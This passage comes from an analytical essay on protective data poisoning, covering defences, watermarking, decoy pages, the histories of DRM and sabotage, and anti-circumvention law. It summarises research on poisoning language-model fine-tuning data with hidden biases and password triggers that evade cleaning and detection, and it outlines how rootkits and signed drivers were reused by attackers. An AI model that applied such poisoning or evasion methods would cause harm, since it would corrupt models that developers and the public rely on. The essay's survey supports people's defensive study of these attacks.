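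Private companies may do more. Neither study could see their filters, and a company has good reason to keep its defences secret.

Researchers mostly agree on what developers should do. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking facts, commands and program behaviour, and using public disclosures to identify sites that serve poison. The propaganda study suggests treating comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of the same page over time. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security, also recommends verifying where data came from, but calls preventing poisoning in large training pipelines an open challenge. None of the three works shows a developer adopting these proposals because of protective poisoning.

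Recent work also shows that checking the content alone is not enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created fine-tuning data that looked like ordinary short answers but made models favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. None of the 11 cleaning methods they tried reliably removed the effect, including one that used a language model with a full description of the attack and another that rewrote every answer. Inspecting the finished model sometimes revealed that something was wrong, though less often when a password triggered the behaviour.

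This attack is harder to carry out from the open web than the result suggests. In the main experiments, all the training examples were poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data, so a few hundred pages would probably have no effect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers a more accessible target, datasets that the public contributes to. It tested three programs that look for unusual examples and a language model that judged quality and safety. In most configurations, these detectors found none of the poison.

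Careful attackers can therefore already get past content checks without help from artists. Poison Fountain might lead developers to run code before training on it, which would expose broken logic. Running the code would be less useful against a backdoor that works without errors. Checking where data comes from would help against both, so it is the most useful practice that protective poisoning could encourage.

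A developer who stopped trusting unfamiliar sites would lose honest writing from small sites, and the loss would be worst for languages with little text online. According to the propaganda study, those languages are also easier to poison, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of the total.

Protective poison would help developers more if they knew which items were poisoned. Han and colleagues gave their cleaning program a few examples that an expert had confirmed as poisoned and some confirmed as clean. In tests with small pictures and attacks that had no trigger, the program found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures while discarding less than 2% of the data. The confirmed examples came from the same attack as the other poisoned pictures, so a set of Nightshade pictures would not necessarily help to find a backdoor. Examples also help only if somebody discloses them,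 and Nightshade's makers advise artists not to do so.

### Declaring the poison

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025) argue in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* that people who poison data for a good reason have a duty to tell the data's legitimate users that it is poisoned. They propose adding a watermark, a faint pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect.

A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers, and the key is a list of the same length. To test a picture, the user multiplies each number by the matching number in the key and adds up the results. The watermark nudges some of the picture's numbers in the direction of the key. Each nudge is too small to see, but together they raise the total well above that of an unmarked picture.

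If someone adds the watermark after the poison, the number of values to change is:

q ≥ (2 ÷ ε) × √(2d × ln(1/ω))

Here d is how many numbers the picture contains, ε is the largest change allowed to any of them, and the test separates a marked picture from an unmarked one with probability at least 1 − 2ω. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 numbers. If each can change by up to 8 steps out of 255 and the test must work 98% of the time, q is about 75,000, or half the picture. Under the same conditions, a program that adds the poison and the watermark together can keep them apart and needs about half as many numbers.

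Zhu and colleagues imagine a company that publishes its driving footage in a form that models can't learn from. A research laboratory that accepts the company's terms receives a key, which it uses to confirm that the footage is poisoned and to remove the poison. Someone who takes the footage without permission can't do either, because they don't have the key.

This protects a developer who had permission, and who has one of the strongest complaints against undeclared poison. It doesn't protect the public if an unauthorised developer trains on the footage, because that developer has no key and the model's users don't know there is a problem. It also works better for a company with registered customers than for an artist who posts pictures publicly.

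If artists gave their keys to a trusted third party, investigators could set declared poison aside, as in the second test in the invented example. An attacker might register a key too, so a watermark should count only as a declaration, not as proof of good intentions. But registering would mean giving up some anonymity, which a hostile poisoner has more reason to value than an artist who signs the work.

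A public label would be simpler and would protect everyone, since any developer could leave the picture out. It would suit artists who only want to stay out of the training data, provided that developers don't use a tool like LightShed to clean the picture and train on it anyway. But it would defeat the purpose for artists who want to punish a developer, because that only works if the developer doesn't notice the poison.

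Creators who mainly want proof that someone used their work may not need poison. In *SpectralCanary*, Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) blend a faint trace of one secret picture into every picture in a collection. If somebody fine-tunes an image generator on the collection, the trace carries over into the generator's own pictures, where the collection's owner can test for it. With 30 generated pictures per model, the test was right about 95% of the time on average, but only 58.5% of the time in its worst setting, where the person training the model had altered the pictures.

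The trace had almost no measurable effect on the quality of the models' output. But it only supplies evidence, and an artist would still need a court or a cooperative company to act on it. The researchers also tested fine-tuned models, not base models trained on billions of pictures.

### Decoys that are true

Site owners have a similar alternative to false text. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced an optional service that leads suspected scrapers into a maze of true but irrelevant AI-generated pages. Cloudflare prepares the pages in advance, hides the links to them from human visitors and verified crawlers, and tells search engines not to index them.

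The links also carry a standard tag telling crawlers not to follow them. According to Cloudflare's current documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, bots that respect the tag will avoid the maze. Cloudflare records details about the bots that enter and uses this information to help other customers block AI bots. The company reasoned in its announcement that no person would click four links deep into such pages, so any visitor who did was almost certainly a bot.

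This design avoids most of the objections to Nepenthes and Poison Fountain. It spares crawlers that follow the rules, and a model that trains on the pages should learn nothing false. It also does not help an attacker hide false material, since a search for such material should not flag true pages. The main weakness is that a language model writes the pages and may get some facts wrong. Cloudflare's announcement does not describe how the company checks them.

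Many site owners want to make unauthorised crawling expensive and to find out who is doing it, and decoy pages with accurate content would let them do both. Such pages would not help the founders of Poison Fountain, who want models to get worse.

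## How copy-protection sabotage was reused by others

Shawn Shan compared Nightshade to DRM, which has a long enough record to test the comparison. Record companies and game publishers spent years interfering with people who copied or cheated, and attackers later took over some of their tools. The implications for data poisoning depend on whether the attackers took working code, a technique or an excuse.

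### What Sony BMG put on its CDs

In the summer of 2005, John Guarino, a Manhattan computer repairman, kept finding the same oddly named files on his customers' machines. When he deleted them, the CD drives stopped working, and he usually had to reinstall Windows. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006) reports that on 30 September he found the files on his own PC just after playing an album by the singer Amerie, released by Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company.

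The files belonged to XCP, a copy-protection program that Sony BMG licensed from a small British company, First 4 Internet, and put on 52 albums. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, the Princeton computer scientists Halderman and Felten took the program apart and described how it worked.

Windows at that time automatically ran any program it found on a newly inserted disc. XCP's installer displayed a licence agreement and, while waiting for the user's answer, checked whether any of nearly 200 listed copying programs were running. If one was still open after 30 seconds, the installer ejected the disc. If the user accepted the licence, it installed drivers (programs that control a piece of hardware) between Windows and the CD drive. From then on, any program except Sony BMG's own player received random noise instead of music when it tried to read a protected disc. Sony BMG's player could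 make up to three copies.

So far this resembles a site that serves false text to crawlers and real pages to everyone else. But a user who found the drivers could remove them, so First 4 Internet used a rootkit, software that hides files and programs from the computer's owner, to try to prevent this. The rootkit altered four of the functions that Windows uses to list files, running programs and settings, so that the lists left out every item whose name began with "$sys$".

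The rule applied to anyone's files. Mika Stahlberg of F-Secure, a Finnish security company, demonstrated this for MIT Technology Review by renaming the Windows calculator "$sys$calc.exe". The calculator still ran but no longer appeared in the list of running programs.

Guarino had sent his findings to F-Secure, which warned Sony BMG in October. *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007), a legal history of the affair, dates the warning to 4 October, while MIT Technology Review dates it to 17 October. The discs were still on sale on 31 October, when the security expert Mark Russinovich described the rootkit on his blog. Thomas Hesse, a Sony BMG executive, responded on the radio: "Most people, I think, don't even know what a rootkit is".

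### What other people hid there

Players who cheated at games were among the first to use it. Blizzard, the maker of the online game World of Warcraft, looked for cheating with Warden, a program that scanned the other programs running on a player's computer. Engadget's *Sony's DRM aids cheating in World of Warcraft* (2005) reported that players were using Sony BMG's software to hide their cheats from Warden. They only had to add the prefix to a file's name. Boing Boing (2005) passed on the trick three days after Russinovich's post, presenting it as a way to avoid Blizzard's "spyware".

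Malware appeared less than two weeks after the disclosure. A program that security companies called Stinx-E or Ryknos arrived in spam emails, used the prefix to hide itself and connected to a chat channel. Mulligan and Perzanowski write that an attacker could use the channel to download, delete and run files on the victim's computer. Halderman and Felten count at least two such programs in circulation.

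XCP gave others a rootkit that was already installed. Installing one normally takes administrator rights, but on a computer with XCP, a malicious program without those rights could hide even from the administrator. They did not need XCP to learn how rootkits work, because hackers had been able to download Windows rootkits for free for years. Halderman thought First 4 Internet must have learned the method from sources that also explained its use in malware. The knowledge had passed from attackers to protectors, as it did when Nightshade's makers adapted clean-label poisoning.

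Sony BMG's first web-based uninstaller for XCP left behind a component that any website could use to run programs on the user's computer. The uninstaller for MediaMax, another protection program on Sony BMG's discs, had nearly the same flaw.

More than half a million networks contained at least one computer with XCP, so the potential damage was large, but the known damage from malware was much smaller. Mulligan and Perzanowski think the publicity and the antivirus companies' quick response probably discouraged other attackers. The case shows that strangers will reuse protective code, but not that the damage will be catastrophic.

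### What it cost Sony BMG

In mid-November, Sony BMG announced a recall of 4.7 million XCP discs, about 2.6 million of them unsold. The recall cost roughly $6.5 million in return fees and manufacturing. Buyers who had read the warnings in reviews stayed away. *Get Right with the Man*, an XCP album by the country duo Van Zant, fell from 887th in Amazon's music sales rankings two days after Russinovich's post to 25,802nd by Thanksgiving weekend. Sales in ordinary shops, where customers didn't see the reviews, hardly changed.

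The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, treated the episode as a wrong done to buyers. Its 2007 complaint, *In the Matter of SONY BMG Music Entertainment*, alleged that the company had exposed people to security risks without adequate notice or consent and had made the software unreasonably hard to remove. The settlement, described in the FTC's *CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks, Limited CD Use*, required clear labels, consent before installation and a working uninstaller. Sony BMG also had to pay up to $150 to each customer whose computer was damaged by an attempt to remove the software. The company admitted no violation. In a separate settlement, announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*, it paid $622,000 in penalties and $128,000 in costs and fees.

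Copy protection itself remained lawful, and Sony BMG could still limit copying if it told buyers and got their agreement. But by the end of 2006 no major label was releasing copy-protected CDs. Mulligan and Perzanowski cite the rootkit as one of several reasons.

### Game drivers and the value of a signature

Capcom made a similar mistake in September 2016, when it updated the PC version of its fighting game Street Fighter V with a driver meant to stop players from cheating. The driver ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program can do almost anything to the computer. Windows and modern processors keep ordinary programs out of the kernel, but Capcom's driver let them in, as The Register reported in *Double KO! Capcom's Street Fighter V installs hidden rootkit on PCs* (2016). Any program could give the driver instructions, and the driver would switch off a processor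 safeguard, run the instructions with full kernel rights and switch the safeguard back on.

Capcom had described the update as "not DRM". It began withdrawing the driver almost as soon as players complained. PCGamesN, which compared the case to Sony BMG's, reported that a version without the driver was available by 24 September.

Capcom's driver could still be used after it was withdrawn from the game. The security company Rapid7 documents a module for Metasploit, a public security-testing toolkit, that uses the driver to run code in the Windows kernel. The module works on Windows 7 through early builds of Windows 11; Microsoft blocked the driver in later builds. Evidence of criminal use is limited. *Capcom.sys*, a reference page with no named author, lists the driver as exploited in real attacks but names no attacker or victim.

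A much better documented case involves Genshin Impact, a role-playing game released in September 2020. In late July 2022, an intruder who already controlled administrator accounts in an organisation's network wanted to disable its antivirus software so that ransomware could encrypt its files. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus* describes how the intruder copied the game's anti-cheat driver onto the machines, which didn't need to have the game installed, and sent it a list of programs to shut down. The driver shut down the antivirus software from inside the kernel. After several failed attempts, the ransomware began encrypting files.

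The intruder used this driver because Windows trusted it. A driver needs a valid digital signature to load into the kernel, and malware authors usually have to steal one or get one by deception. The authorities that issue signatures can cancel a stolen signing key, but nobody had stolen this driver's key, and its signature was still valid when Trend Micro published its report. Even a corrected version of the driver would have left the old, signed copies in circulation.

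The driver's developer, miHoYo, had been warned. Players noticed soon after the game's release that the driver stayed on a computer after they uninstalled the game. Kento Oki, a programmer, published a demonstration of what an attacker could do with the driver and reported the problem to miHoYo, which did not accept that it was a vulnerability.

Attackers also reuse drivers that have nothing to do with copying or cheating. Check Point Research found a campaign that used more than 2,500 variants of an old driver from a security product to shut down other security programs. Attackers want trusted code with kernel rights, whatever its original purpose, and a picture treated with Nightshade gives them neither trusted code nor kernel rights.

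### Decoys, MediaDefender and the Berman bill

Record companies also sabotaged file-sharing networks, which is much closer to data poisoning. From about 2002 they paid firms such as Overpeer and MediaDefender to flood the networks with decoys, files named after popular songs that contained noise, silence or a short loop. In 2003 people who tried to download Madonna's new album found recordings of her swearing at them. Hackers soon defaced her website and posted the real songs there.

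A decoy, like a poisoned picture, is false material left where strangers will take it without permission. Decoys worked for a time. Jian Liang, Keith Ross and colleagues found in 2005 that more than half the copies of many popular songs on the file-sharing network KaZaA were bad. File sharers adapted by relying on trusted uploaders and checking files against known fingerprints, and security researchers now recommend roughly the same methods to AI developers.

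Decoys contained no code that attackers could take over, but attackers may have copied a technique from them. Songs in Microsoft's protected format could open a web page to obtain a licence. PC World reported at the end of 2004 that Overpeer was using this feature to show adverts to people who downloaded its files. In January 2005 the antivirus company Panda Software described two Trojans (malicious programs disguised as something harmless) that used the same feature to install unwanted software. The attackers could have got the idea from Overpeer or from Microsoft's documentation.

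MediaDefender's own use of its tools caused more serious trouble. Over a holiday weekend in May 2008, a flood of connection requests knocked out the website and email of Revision3, an internet television company that distributed its own programmes through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Its chief executive, Jim Louderback, traced the flood to MediaDefender and published an account of it. MediaDefender had been using Revision3's server without permission to list its decoy files. When Revision3 closed the gap, MediaDefender's machines kept trying to reconnect, thousands of times a second. The firm said it had not intended an attack, but its automated retaliation had hit a company that had infringed nobody's copyright.

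Six years earlier, Congress had considered giving such firms legal protection. Howard Berman, a Democratic congressman from a district near Hollywood, introduced the Peer to Peer Piracy Prevention Act in July 2002. It would have freed copyright owners from civil and criminal liability for "disabling, interfering with, blocking, diverting" or otherwise impairing the unauthorised sharing of their works on public networks. Berman wanted to remove legal doubts about decoys and interdiction, in which a company's computers tie up a file sharer's connection so nobody else can download from it.

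The bill did not let copyright owners delete or alter files on anyone's computer, and they lost their immunity if they caused a file sharer more than $50 of damage to other property, or any economic loss to a third party. They also had to tell the Justice Department which technologies they planned to use at least seven days in advance. Under these limits, the bill would not have excused what happened to Revision3. But a wrongly targeted file sharer could sue under the bill's new right only for losses above $250, and only after going through the Attorney General.

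Digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, objected that copyright owners would decide for themselves who was infringing, and that jammed connections would affect innocent users. The House never voted on the bill, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, and Berman did not revive it. Record companies kept using simple decoys, for which they probably didn't need the bill, so it would have most helped people who wanted to use harsher methods.

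This history bears on how legal toleration of protective poisoning could lead to hostile poisoning. Society tolerated decoys for years without a law protecting them, and when someone proposed one, the debate was about bystanders and who would decide. A similar law for protective poisoning would raise both questions, and the first would be harder because anyone who uses a poisoned model could be a bystander.

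### Programmers who broke their own packages

In January 2022 Marak Squires sabotaged two free JavaScript packages that he maintained. One, colors, adds colour to text on a programmer's screen and had more than 20 million downloads a week. He released a version that printed "LIBERTY" and then gibberish in an endless loop. He also emptied faker, which generates sample data for tests. He had complained in 2020 that large companies were using his work without paying him.

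His grievance was similar to that of many artists. Some programmers sympathised, and a few argued that he could do what he liked with his own code. But GitHub temporarily suspended his account, npm (the registry that distributes the packages) restored a working version of colors, and a group of volunteers took over developing faker under a new name.

A harsher case followed in March, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The maintainer of node-ipc, a package that helps programs communicate, added code that used a computer's internet address to estimate its location. If the estimate was Russia or Belarus, the code overwrote the computer's files with heart symbols. The maintainer removed the destructive code within about a day, then released versions that only left a message about peace on the user's desktop.

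Around the same time, several other maintainers added anti-war messages to their packages without destroying anything. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defended protest as free speech but condemned code that damaged people's computers. It suggested that maintainers put their messages in the notes that accompany each change to the code.

In this case the excuse did spread, but people copied the mild version more than the destructive one, and the community tolerated protest as long as it didn't harm users. Criminals didn't need the example, since in 2018 an attacker had already persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, another popular package, to hand over control, and then used the package to steal cryptocurrency.

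Squires's sabotage is harder to defend than the artists' poisoning in one respect, because he had invited the public to use his packages and his users had kept to the terms. The artists had not invited anyone to scrape their pictures. Slopinator's uploads to GitHub are harder still to defend, because they are disguised as useful code from the start.

### How far the comparison holds

| Case | Did others reuse the code? | Did the technique spread? | Did the excuse spread? |
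|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG's XCP | Yes, in malware and game cheats | It came from malware authors in the first place | Half-jokingly, to justify hiding from Warden |
| Capcom's driver | In a public testing tool; no named attack | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Genshin Impact's driver | Yes, in a ransomware attack | Attackers already misused other drivers this way | No sign of it |
| File-sharing decoys | No | Possibly, to two Trojans | No sign of it |
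| Sabotaged packages | No sign of it | Mostly as harmless messages | Yes, among other maintainers |

The clearest cases all involve reused code, and DRM and data poisoning differ most in this respect. XCP and the game drivers ran with high privileges on other people's computers. Once they were installed, or once Windows was set to trust them, anybody could use them. A poisoned picture has no effect until a developer trains on it. It gives nobody access to the developer's computer, and a second poisoner cannot use it to do something its maker never intended. After the Sony BMG affair, Stewart Baker, a US Homeland Security official, told copyright owners that "it's your intellectual property; it's not your computer". An artist who alters a picture on their own website changes nothing on anyone else's computer, at least until somebody else copies the picture there.

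XCP allows a fairly direct test of which kind of protection others reuse, because it contained both. The drivers that returned noise to unauthorised programs were the part most like Nightshade, while the rootkit hid the copy-protection software. The cheats and Trojans used the rootkit, and Halderman and Felten do not report anyone finding a use for the noise.

Attackers apparently left other protections alone. XCP discs carried an extra data track that kept Windows from recognizing the music, but users could defeat it by covering the disc's outer edge with a felt-tip pen. Earlier discs had relied entirely on layouts of this kind. Some would not play on ordinary CD players, and one by Celine Dion could stop a Macintosh from restarting. These discs were a nuisance to paying customers but left nothing on the computer for attackers to use.

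MediaMax version 5 installed some of its files before the user had accepted anything. It also let any user of the computer replace its code with a malicious program, which would run with nearly full control when somebody next inserted a disc. Sony BMG sold about 5.7 million discs with that version, nearly twice the FTC's figure for XCP, yet Halderman and Felten, who list the Trojans that used XCP, mention none that used MediaMax. Attackers seem to have cared more about convenience than the number of targets. To exploit MediaMax, they first needed some access to the computer, whereas XCP required only a file name.

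A protective poison could become as easy for others to exploit as XCP was if it contained a trigger, as a backdoor does. Anyone who learned the trigger could then use it against any affected model, just as anyone who learned XCP's "$sys$" prefix could hide a file. Glaze, Nightshade and Poison Fountain have no trigger, and the most useful lesson toolmakers could take from Sony BMG is probably to avoid adding one.

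Poison Fountain's shared feed resembles node-ipc, whose new versions reached programmers automatically. A site owner who relays an anonymous developer's feed is also in much the same position as Sony BMG was when it accepted First 4 Internet's dangerous copy protection. Halderman and Felten explain that First 4 Internet was a start-up with little reputation to lose, so it had less reason than Sony BMG to avoid risks, and that Sony BMG probably didn't understand the technology well enough to object.

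The Sony BMG affair seems to have made people less tolerant of intrusive protection, at least for a while. Capcom took care to say that its driver was not DRM and dropped it almost at once. But this restraint did not last. Four years later, Genshin Impact's driver stayed on players' computers after they had removed the game, and its developer saw nothing to fix. None of the attackers in these cases is known to have used Sony BMG's or Capcom's actions as an excuse. The criminals took the code and did not need a justification. The maintainers who did borrow an argument were protesters who put their names to their work.

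Outsiders could limit the harm from XCP only because they could take it apart and tell people what they found. Mulligan and Perzanowski write that other researchers had discovered problems with Sony BMG's protection before Russinovich, but he was the first to reveal the rootkit publicly because fear of anti-circumvention law had discouraged others. The law that protected the company's software thus also helped keep the hiding place inside it secret for a few weeks in 2005. They recommended that Congress permanently exempt security research and tools for removing harmful protection.

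## How anti-circumvention law grew and whether it reaches poisoned works

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, is the anti-circumvention law that discouraged researchers from speaking up about Sony BMG's discs. If it covers Glaze or Nightshade as a technical protection, a company that removed either one's changes from pictures before training on them might break the law, and so might a researcher who published a program for removing them. No court seems to have ruled on this. But since late 2025 American judges have decided a series of scraping disputes under section 1201, many of them involving AI companies, and their reasoning answers much of the question.

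### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 covers two kinds of protection. An access control, such as the encryption on a DVD, blocks access to a work until people do what the copyright owner requires. A copy control lets people see or hear the work but hinders copying and other uses that need the owner's permission.

| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round it | Unlawful | Lawful under section 1201, though the copying may infringe copyright |
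| Making or supplying a tool for getting round it | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Congress left the gap on purpose so that people with lawful access to a work could still copy from it where fair use allows.

Judge Saylor (2026) explained in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, issued in a dispute over AI-generated music, that two definitions decide most cases. A measure "effectively controls access" if it ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. To circumvent a measure is to descramble or decrypt the work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the owner's authority. A tool is unlawful if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial purpose, or if its seller markets it for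 circumvention.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, can exempt groups of people from the ban if it prevents them from using a work lawfully. These exemptions can allow people to get around an access control, but not to make or supply circumvention tools.

### From watermarks to game bots

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record and electronics companies, invited the public to attack the protections it was considering for digital music. Most were watermarks hidden in the sound. A team led by Edward Felten, who later helped analyze Sony BMG's discs, reported that it had defeated all of the watermarks. The team gave up any claim to the prize money so that it could publish. In April 2001, shortly before the team was to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh, an executive of the Recording Industry Association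 of America (RIAA) wrote to warn Felten that publication could lead to legal action under the DMCA. The team withdrew the paper.

Felten then sued for a ruling that he was free to publish. The RIAA said it had never meant to take him to court, and the team presented the paper at another conference in August, after the letter had delayed the research for four months. A judge dismissed the suit in November because he saw no live dispute, so no court decided whether a paper on removing a hidden signal counts as a circumvention tool. This is the older case most similar to Glaze, because the protection was a slight alteration to the work itself.

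Companies also tried to use section 1201 against competitors. Lexmark's printers ran an electronic handshake with each toner cartridge, and Static Control sold chips that imitated it so that other firms' cartridges would work. Lexmark argued that the handshake controlled access to the copyrighted program in its printers. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed, because anyone who had bought a printer could read the program straight from its memory. The judges compared the handshake to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit applied the same reasoning to a drilling-data firm that made users plug in a USB key, because an ordinary database program could open the firm's database without the key.

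Chamberlain, which made garage door openers, brought a similar claim against Skylink, which sold a universal remote control. Chamberlain's openers used a code that changed with each use, and Skylink's remote worked without it. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink in 2004. It held that section 1201 applies only where the access is reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects, and that homeowners do not infringe copyright by opening their own garages.

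Six years later the Ninth Circuit refused to require that connection. MDY sold Glider, a program that played World of Warcraft for its users and evaded Warden, Blizzard's anti-cheating software. The court considered the parts of the game separately. It found that Warden did not control access to the game's code or to its individual images and sounds, because buyers already had those on their own computers. But Warden did control access to the live game world, which exists only during a connection to Blizzard's servers, so Glider was an unlawful tool with respect to that part of the game.

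Courts still disagree about whether an anti-circumvention claim requires a connection to copyright infringement. Copying a style does not in itself infringe copyright, so under the Federal Circuit's approach, an artist who sued over a program for removing Glaze would probably lose for that reason alone. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and many of the large AI developers, the artist would not have to show infringement, only that Glaze is the kind of measure the law protects.

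### Robots.txt, SearchGuard and YouTube

Publishers have asked judges to enforce robots.txt files that failed to keep crawlers out. Ziff Davis, the owner of Mashable, CNET and more than 40 other titles, sued OpenAI partly for ignoring the files on its sites. Judge Stein (2025) dismissed that claim in December 2025 in *Opinion & Order*, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. He reasoned that a crawler can reach the page without applying any information or process, so the file does not control access. Stein added that circumvention requires an act that disables the measure, which disregarding a request does not do.

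Ziff Davis tried again, alleging that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file and then reconfigured its crawler to bypass it. Three days after the first ruling, according to Barry Sookman's blog, Stein refused to let the company add these allegations to its complaint. He reasoned that even if they were true, the file stopped only crawlers whose makers chose to obey it. An American site owner who wants help from section 1201 therefore has to put up an actual barrier.

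Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 to send a small test to any unfamiliar visitor to its search pages. A person's browser solves the test without the person noticing, while software that sends queries in bulk usually can't solve it. Google sued SerpApi, a company that collects and resells search results, accusing it of disguising its queries as human ones and passing solved tests on to browsers that had never taken them.

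According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole suit on 20 July 2026 for reasons that had little to do with the technology. Google's complaint said that some search results contain copyrighted content and some do not. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, so she permanently dismissed the claims over results that contain none. Other results include a licensed photograph in a side panel, but a protective measure must operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google had pleaded no facts showing that the photographs' owners had agreed to SearchGuard. She gave Google 21 days to add such facts. She also found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention and that a company need not own the copyright to sue.

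Google's new complaint relied on its licence with Reddit. According to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*, Google alleged that Reddit had specifically asked it to use technical measures against scrapers. SerpApi (2026) objected that Google had not shown the court the wording of any licence. It also pointed out that Google's only example pictures were old photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays, and said the Ruth photograph was already in the public domain. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the remaining claims on 9 November. She again gave Google 21 days to amend, but Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, thought the case might be near its end.

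Critics of section 1201 were pleased with the July ruling. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argued that the section was meant for DRM and that Google was trying to put a toll booth on the open web. Few opponents of Google's lawsuit would like to admit that his argument would apply equally to an artist who used the section against a scraper.

Reddit did better when it sued SerpApi and Perplexity over the same system. Perplexity, an AI answer engine, allegedly bought SerpApi's service to collect Reddit posts from Google's pages. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July that Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York had let the main claims proceed. SerpApi had argued that a measure cannot control access to a page that any person may read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that Engelmayer responded by comparing the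 system to a front door that uses facial recognition to open only for residents. Reddit also succeeded on the issue of authority, where Google had failed, because it described specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorised access.

Engelmayer dismissed one of Reddit's section 1201 claims, which treated SearchGuard as a copy control. He held that SearchGuard controls who can get the content, not what they do with it afterwards. Glaze, by contrast, lets anyone get the picture, and its cloak takes effect only when somebody trains on it.

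The largest group of cases concerns YouTube. The site plays videos to anyone but scrambles the address of the underlying file with a "rolling cipher", a code that changes periodically. Programs such as YT-DLP find the file and download it. Record companies say that the music generators Suno and Udio collected training data this way. The generators' developers reply that the cipher is only a copy control, because anybody can listen for free, and that section 1201 allows people to bypass copy controls.

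Judge Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, let the claim against Udio proceed in April because he could not classify the cipher without evidence of how it works. Saylor did the same in the case against Suno in August. Other judges have been more willing to side with the owners. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* reports that a magistrate judge in Cordova v. Huneault, a dispute between two YouTube creators, found that the cipher qualifies as an access control even though the videos are free to view. SDNY Blog reports that Judge Lewis Kaplan let creators pursue a claim that Runway, which makes an AI video generator, had switched between internet addresses to escape YouTube's limits on bulk requests.

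Some legal authority also supports the developers. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* cites a 2017 ruling from California that the ban on circumvention does not cover technology that permits access and only restricts copying. YouTube creators have sued Apple over its training data, and Apple says they are using the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*.

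An appeals court may decide this question, at least for New York and Connecticut. Yout, a site for downloading YouTube videos, asked a Connecticut court in 2020 to declare its service lawful after the RIAA got Google to remove links to it. Van der Sar (2025) reports in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* that Yout lost in 2022 and appealed. The appeal was still pending when Hellerstein ruled in April 2026.

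The judges who let these claims proceed decided only that the complaints were plausible if everything in them was true, not that an AI company had broken the law. Saylor's review of the older cases gives a usable test. A measure can control access even if it doesn't keep everyone out, but not if people can easily reach the work without encountering it. Someone who uses the authorised way in does not circumvent the measure, even if they lack permission to use it. In one case Saylor cites, a judge held that a company had not circumvented anything by entering another firm's website with a password issued to somebody else.

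### Whether a perturbation controls anything

The idea that section 1201 might protect Glaze comes from its makers. In their 2023 reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues wrote that using Glaze on a picture is probably both an explicit opt-out from training and a measure that controls access. They left open whether the section covers Glaze and attempts to defeat it. The scraping rulings, which all came later, make it less likely that it does.

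After the Ziff Davis ruling, even an explicit opt-out is not enough on its own to gain protection under section 1201. A cloak is also an odd way to give notice, because its makers designed it to be barely noticeable to people.

An artist can easily meet some of the law's requirements. A painting is a copyrighted work, and an artist who owns the copyright and runs the program supplies the authority that Google lacked. An illustrator who has sold the rights in a book cover to its publisher may not be able to supply that authority. A platform would need terms that let it cloak its members' pictures.

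The argument fails because treating a picture does not control access to it. The Sixth Circuit has compared access controls to locks on a house, and by that comparison a treated picture has no lock on any door. It opens in any browser, and a crawler that downloads it receives every pixel. Nobody has to enter a password, pass a test or buy a licensed player first.

An artist could reply that the protected work is the original picture and the posted version is a scrambled copy, which a program such as LightShed descrambles. But scrambling keeps a work from people who can't undo it, and anyone can see what a Glazed painting shows. The definition also presupposes an authorised way to get access to the work, such as the DVD players a film studio can license. Glaze has no equivalent, because its makers never meant anyone to undo the cloak.

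The Reddit ruling suggests a better reply. If a measure may let people in and keep machines out, perhaps Glaze does that too, since a person sees the painting and a model detects something else. But SearchGuard refuses to send the page to a machine, while Glaze leaves the whole picture available and distorts what a model learns only if the model gets access to it.

Treating the perturbation as a copy control raises a different problem, because a copy control has to limit the exercise of one of the owner's legal rights, such as making copies or adaptations. Glaze hinders the imitation of a style, which copyright allows, but a Glazed picture is as easy to copy as any other. The artist would have the strongest case against someone whose fine-tuned model would otherwise reproduce something protected, such as a recognisable comic-book character. Glaze would then obstruct an act that the owner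 could forbid, and a court might call it a copy control for that purpose.

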